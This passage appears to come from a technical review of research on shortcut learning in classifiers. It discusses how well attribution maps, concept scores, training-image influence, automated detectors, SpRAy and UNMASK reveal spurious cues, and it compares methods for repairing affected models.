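where tag is 1 or 0, and bones is +1 if the bones look pre-pubertal and −1 if they do not. The margin is 4 for the pre-puberty training images and −4 for the others, so the network gets all of them right. If an older child's X-ray has a tag, the margin is 2 and the network wrongly predicts "pre-puberty". For a younger child without a tag it is −2, and the network misses the class. At a hospital that does not use tags, the network would never predict "pre-puberty" at all, although the weight for the bones has the sign a doctor expects.

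Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, measured how much of a class networks miss in this way. For most of their tasks, they chose 800 training images so that 98% of one class had a cue and 98% of the other lacked it. The 200 validation images had the same pattern. The table gives the networks' accuracy before any repair. A group is all test images with the same class and the same cue value, so the last column shows recall for only part of a class.

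| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Healthy tissue or cancer | Hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond or not | Sex | 92.0% | 80.3% | 38.2% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of follicle | 89.3% | 84.5% | 48.1% |

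In the first three tasks, all four groups were the same size in the test set. The follicle data already contained the correlation between size and stage, so the researchers did not have to create one there.

The worst group in the tissue task is either tumours from the hospital that supplied mostly healthy samples or healthy samples from the other hospital. The 99% validation accuracy did not reveal the fault, because only 4 of the 200 validation images broke the pattern. The ratio of predictions to cases would not have helped with the squares either, because the errors in the two directions roughly cancelled.

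### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a tag can add the tag to an image and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They used X-rays of hands at five stages of development, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to images of one class only.

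They tested whether each network had the fault. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to the affected class, added the cue, and measured the share that the network then assigned to that class. A network counted as faulty if this share was above 85%, and as sound if it was below 10% for every class and all three cues. They trained five networks of each kind.

This score measures how strongly the cue pulls images into the class, but not how many class members the network misses when the cue is absent. The hand network above would score 100%, but so would a network with the margin 8·tag + 3·bones, which recognises every untagged pre-puberty hand.

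Adebayo and colleagues then compared attribution maps, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. As a rough guide, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows their results for integrated gradients.

| Maps compared | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
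| Faulty network, image with cue; ideal map of the cue alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Sound network, image with cue; ideal map of the cue alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| Faulty and sound network, image with cue | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Faulty and sound network, image without cue | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The first row tests for a known fault. The maps of faulty networks highlighted the tag fairly well but not the blur. An appendix table gives much higher similarities for what seems to be the same blur comparison on hands, from 0.49 to 0.92 across four attribution methods instead of 0.13 to 0.21. The paper does not explain the difference.

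The second and third rows concern false alarms. On the dog photographs, a sound network's map scored 0.77 for similarity to the tag, and a faulty network's map scored 0.79. With plain gradients, the sound network's map scored higher than the faulty network's, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it.

Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, had the highest scores for the known tag, from 0.76 to 0.88. But its maps looked alike for networks with and without the fault. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier research in which maps from methods of this type did not depend on the weights in a network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation may highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it.

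The last row represents an auditor who does not know about the cue and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor to the tag or the stripes, but the numbers are hard to interpret. By their guide, 0.35 means that the maps of faulty and sound networks were only weakly similar. That difference could help the auditor only if it came from the fault, and two sound networks with different random starting weights may also produce different maps. The paper gives no baseline for this. An engineer given a single network also has no sound copy to compare it with.

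### Explanations based on concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how a class's score responds to a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with example images. When they chose the tag or the stripes as the concept, TCAV revealed the faulty networks and raised fewer false alarms than attribution maps, but it did not reveal the blur.

They then used only concepts that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and found no statistically significant difference between faulty and sound networks. In an audit based on expert expectations, the expert's list would contain the wrist and the joints but probably not a hospital tag, so a faulty network could agree with the list as well as a sound one. However, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the concept scores were the same.

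Software can also propose concepts by dividing images into segments. In one test, such a program put the tag in its own segment in only 25% of images, and it worked poorly for stripes and blur.

The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For an X-ray with a tag, a faulty network's most influential training images also tended to have tags, but the auditor had to know to choose a tagged X-ray. One common quality measure counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the test image's true class. This measure improved when the network was faulty, so a high value can give an auditor false confidence.

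For visible cues, the researchers advise explaining an image that contains the suspected cue, and the class the cue pulls it towards. Someone investigating missed members of a class would probably start with the missed images, which lack the cue. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, propose a method that might help. It measures how much each training image influenced a prediction, then highlights the pixels in the training image responsible for that influence. They report that it revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution missed. For a missed X-ray, the method could in principle highlight the tag in the training images, although a person would still have to recognise the tag as irrelevant.

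### Two hundred people judge the models

Measures of similarity between maps do not show what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one type of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings.

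| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without explanations, uninformed participants rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. Each type of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the researchers report these results as statistically significant. The explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not reject the model. Showing participants influential training images also lowered the sound model's rating, which suggests that they had become more distrustful in general rather than detected the fault.

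Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those who saw concept scores typically rejected the faulty model. Participants who saw attribution maps gave it a median rating of 3, whether or not they knew about the shortcuts. Knowing about them did not help on its own, since informed participants who saw no explanations rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

These medians do not show how many people identified the shortcut, or how many rejected a sound model. The participants also differed from the doctors who would audit a medical model. Fifty-one were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. Recognising dog breeds requires less specialist training than reading a hand X-ray, so the study does not show how well radiologists would do.

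Faults are not necessarily easier to find in simple models. Adebayo and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants struggled to find mistakes in linear models of house prices using the coefficients, which are the models' feature weights. This experiment is closer to an audit of weights than the dog experiment is, although a model that predicts prices has no classes to miss.

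Other studies they cite found similar results for images. In one, attribution maps improved people's understanding of a classifier but did little to help them predict its answers on new images. In another, attributions helped no more than showing people the most similar training images.

### A detector that reads explanations

Explanations may contain signs of a fault that people do not notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human reader with a second classifier.

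One team criticised the similarity scores used to test attribution maps for known faults. In its test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965, compared with 1.0 for perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity below 0.00023 between two random images, so the two teams probably scaled their maps differently. A raw score is hard to trust if it depends so much on scaling.

Cardozo and colleagues then trained networks on pictures of simple computer-generated shapes, with 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image). For each cue and type of explanation, they trained a detector on explanations from 70 faulty and 70 sound networks and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The table gives the share it classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

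| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

On the 3D shapes, the detector was right at least 98% of the time even when an attribution map came from an image that lacked the cue and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people would see nothing suspicious in these maps.

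Their results answer only part of the objection, by showing that explanations can differ systematically between faulty and sound networks, even on ordinary images. But each detector was trained on 70 networks with the same cue it was later tested on. An engineer with one suspicious network has no such collection, and would need to know which cue to plant to build one. Training a detector on squares and testing it on stripes would have been closer to looking for an unknown fault.

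A detector might also do well without explanations on images that faulty networks misclassify, because the wrong answers already show that those networks are faulty. These images matter most for missing predictions.

### Grouping explanations and repairing the model

A person can examine many attribution maps more easily if a program sorts them first. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, groups similar maps so that an expert can judge whether the classifier decides sensibly in each group. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps for zeros formed two clear groups, one in which the network relied on colour and one in which it relied on shape.

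Delzer and Bender had less success on harder data. They tried SpRAy on nine dataset versions and could not get usable groups for four of them, including both versions of the hair-colour task. They already knew what the shortcuts were, and some of the successful groupings took so much tuning that they doubted whether someone without this knowledge could have reproduced them.

They also compared five ways of repairing the networks, and the table shows worst-group accuracy for three of them. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and RR-ClArC penalises the network during retraining if its output is sensitive to the cue. The researchers gave both methods the correct group labels.

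| Task | Before repair | Deep feature reweighting | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling or not | 7.3% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Healthy tissue or cancer | 9.2% | 23.0% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Blond or not | 38.2% | 35.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Retraining the last layer helped little with the squares, probably because the smallest groups had only eight images each. It worked best on the follicle data, which allowed 93 images per group.

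Counterfactual distillation alters an image until the network's prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the true class has changed too. If the network now predicts a smile but the only change is a stronger watermark, the expert says no, and the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. This can produce examples for a group that has none, which the other methods cannot do.

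The method had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine dataset versions. However, the expert in these experiments was a network trained on data without the shortcut. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images for most datasets. Bender had helped to develop the method, so an independent comparison would be useful. On a second version of the tissue data, the method lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%, so a repair can make a model miss more cases.

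### Testing a suspected shortcut by editing the text

A program can remove a suspected cue from a text and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process for classifiers such as BERT, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this alone does not show that the classifier relies on the word.

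UNMASK prompts a language model to suggest patterns in the text and write each one as a short program that returns true or false. It keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For each of these, it checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on texts that contain the pattern but belong to another class. These are the texts that a shortcut would cause the classifier to misclassify.

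Finally, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the rewrites. UNMASK confirms a shortcut if the rewrites lower the average probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. In a sample of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

Of ten patterns in the sentence data, UNMASK confirmed nine as shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model. The pattern with by far the strongest association was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but removing it had no reliable effect on either model, so an auditor who knew only the training data would have suspected the wrong pattern.

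Ravuru and Srivastava also tested film-review classifiers, expecting no shortcuts because words such as "terrible" express the sentiment itself. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. This is a weak check for false alarms. A rewrite that preserves the sentiment has to express it in other words, so even a classifier that only counted sentiment words might not change its answer. The test also used only one training run.

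Repairing BERT with the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on sentence pairs designed to expose such shortcuts. In a toxic-comment classifier, UNMASK found patterns for six of eight groups of people whose mention was linked to toxicity, but missed the patterns for men and women.

For each of the eight groups, one repair left this classifier more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones than the same repair based on single words did. An auditor should therefore measure the recall of every class again after a repair.

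### From shortcuts to classes that a model never predicts

None of these experiments planted a class that the model never predicts. A missing class is in one respect easier to search for than an unknown shortcut, because the auditor has a list of classes to examine one by one, while nobody has a list of every tag, stripe or blur that might affect an image. The better results for known shortcuts may therefore partly apply to missing classes, although knowing which class to examine does not tell the auditor why the model misses it.

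Explanations are likely to help less with a class that is never predicted. A faulty network's explanation map can highlight a hospital tag, and a person may notice that the tag does not belong there. The map does not show a low bias term, and most tools explain only predicted classes. Most participants did not reject a model with a visible shortcut, so there is little reason to expect them to notice a class that is absent from every explanation they see.

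The automated methods have a similar gap. UNMASK looks for labels that a classifier predicts too often, so it might find a pattern that makes the classifier assign members of the missing class to another class. It would miss an omission caused by unequal class sizes, a problem that Ravuru and Srivastava say their method cannot detect. The detectors by Cardozo and colleagues could learn to recognise networks with a missing class, but someone would first have to train many such networks.

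The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could lower one class's bias term until its recall falls to zero, and in other copies of the model weaken a feature weight until the same happens. Experts would write down their expectations, then see either the weight differences or the attributions for these models and for sound ones. As in the dog study, half the experts would know that a class might be missing. The researchers would count how often each group identified the missing class and how often it reported one in a sound model. Comparing these groups with another that sees only the recall of each class would show whether the weights and attributions add anything to an ordinary test.
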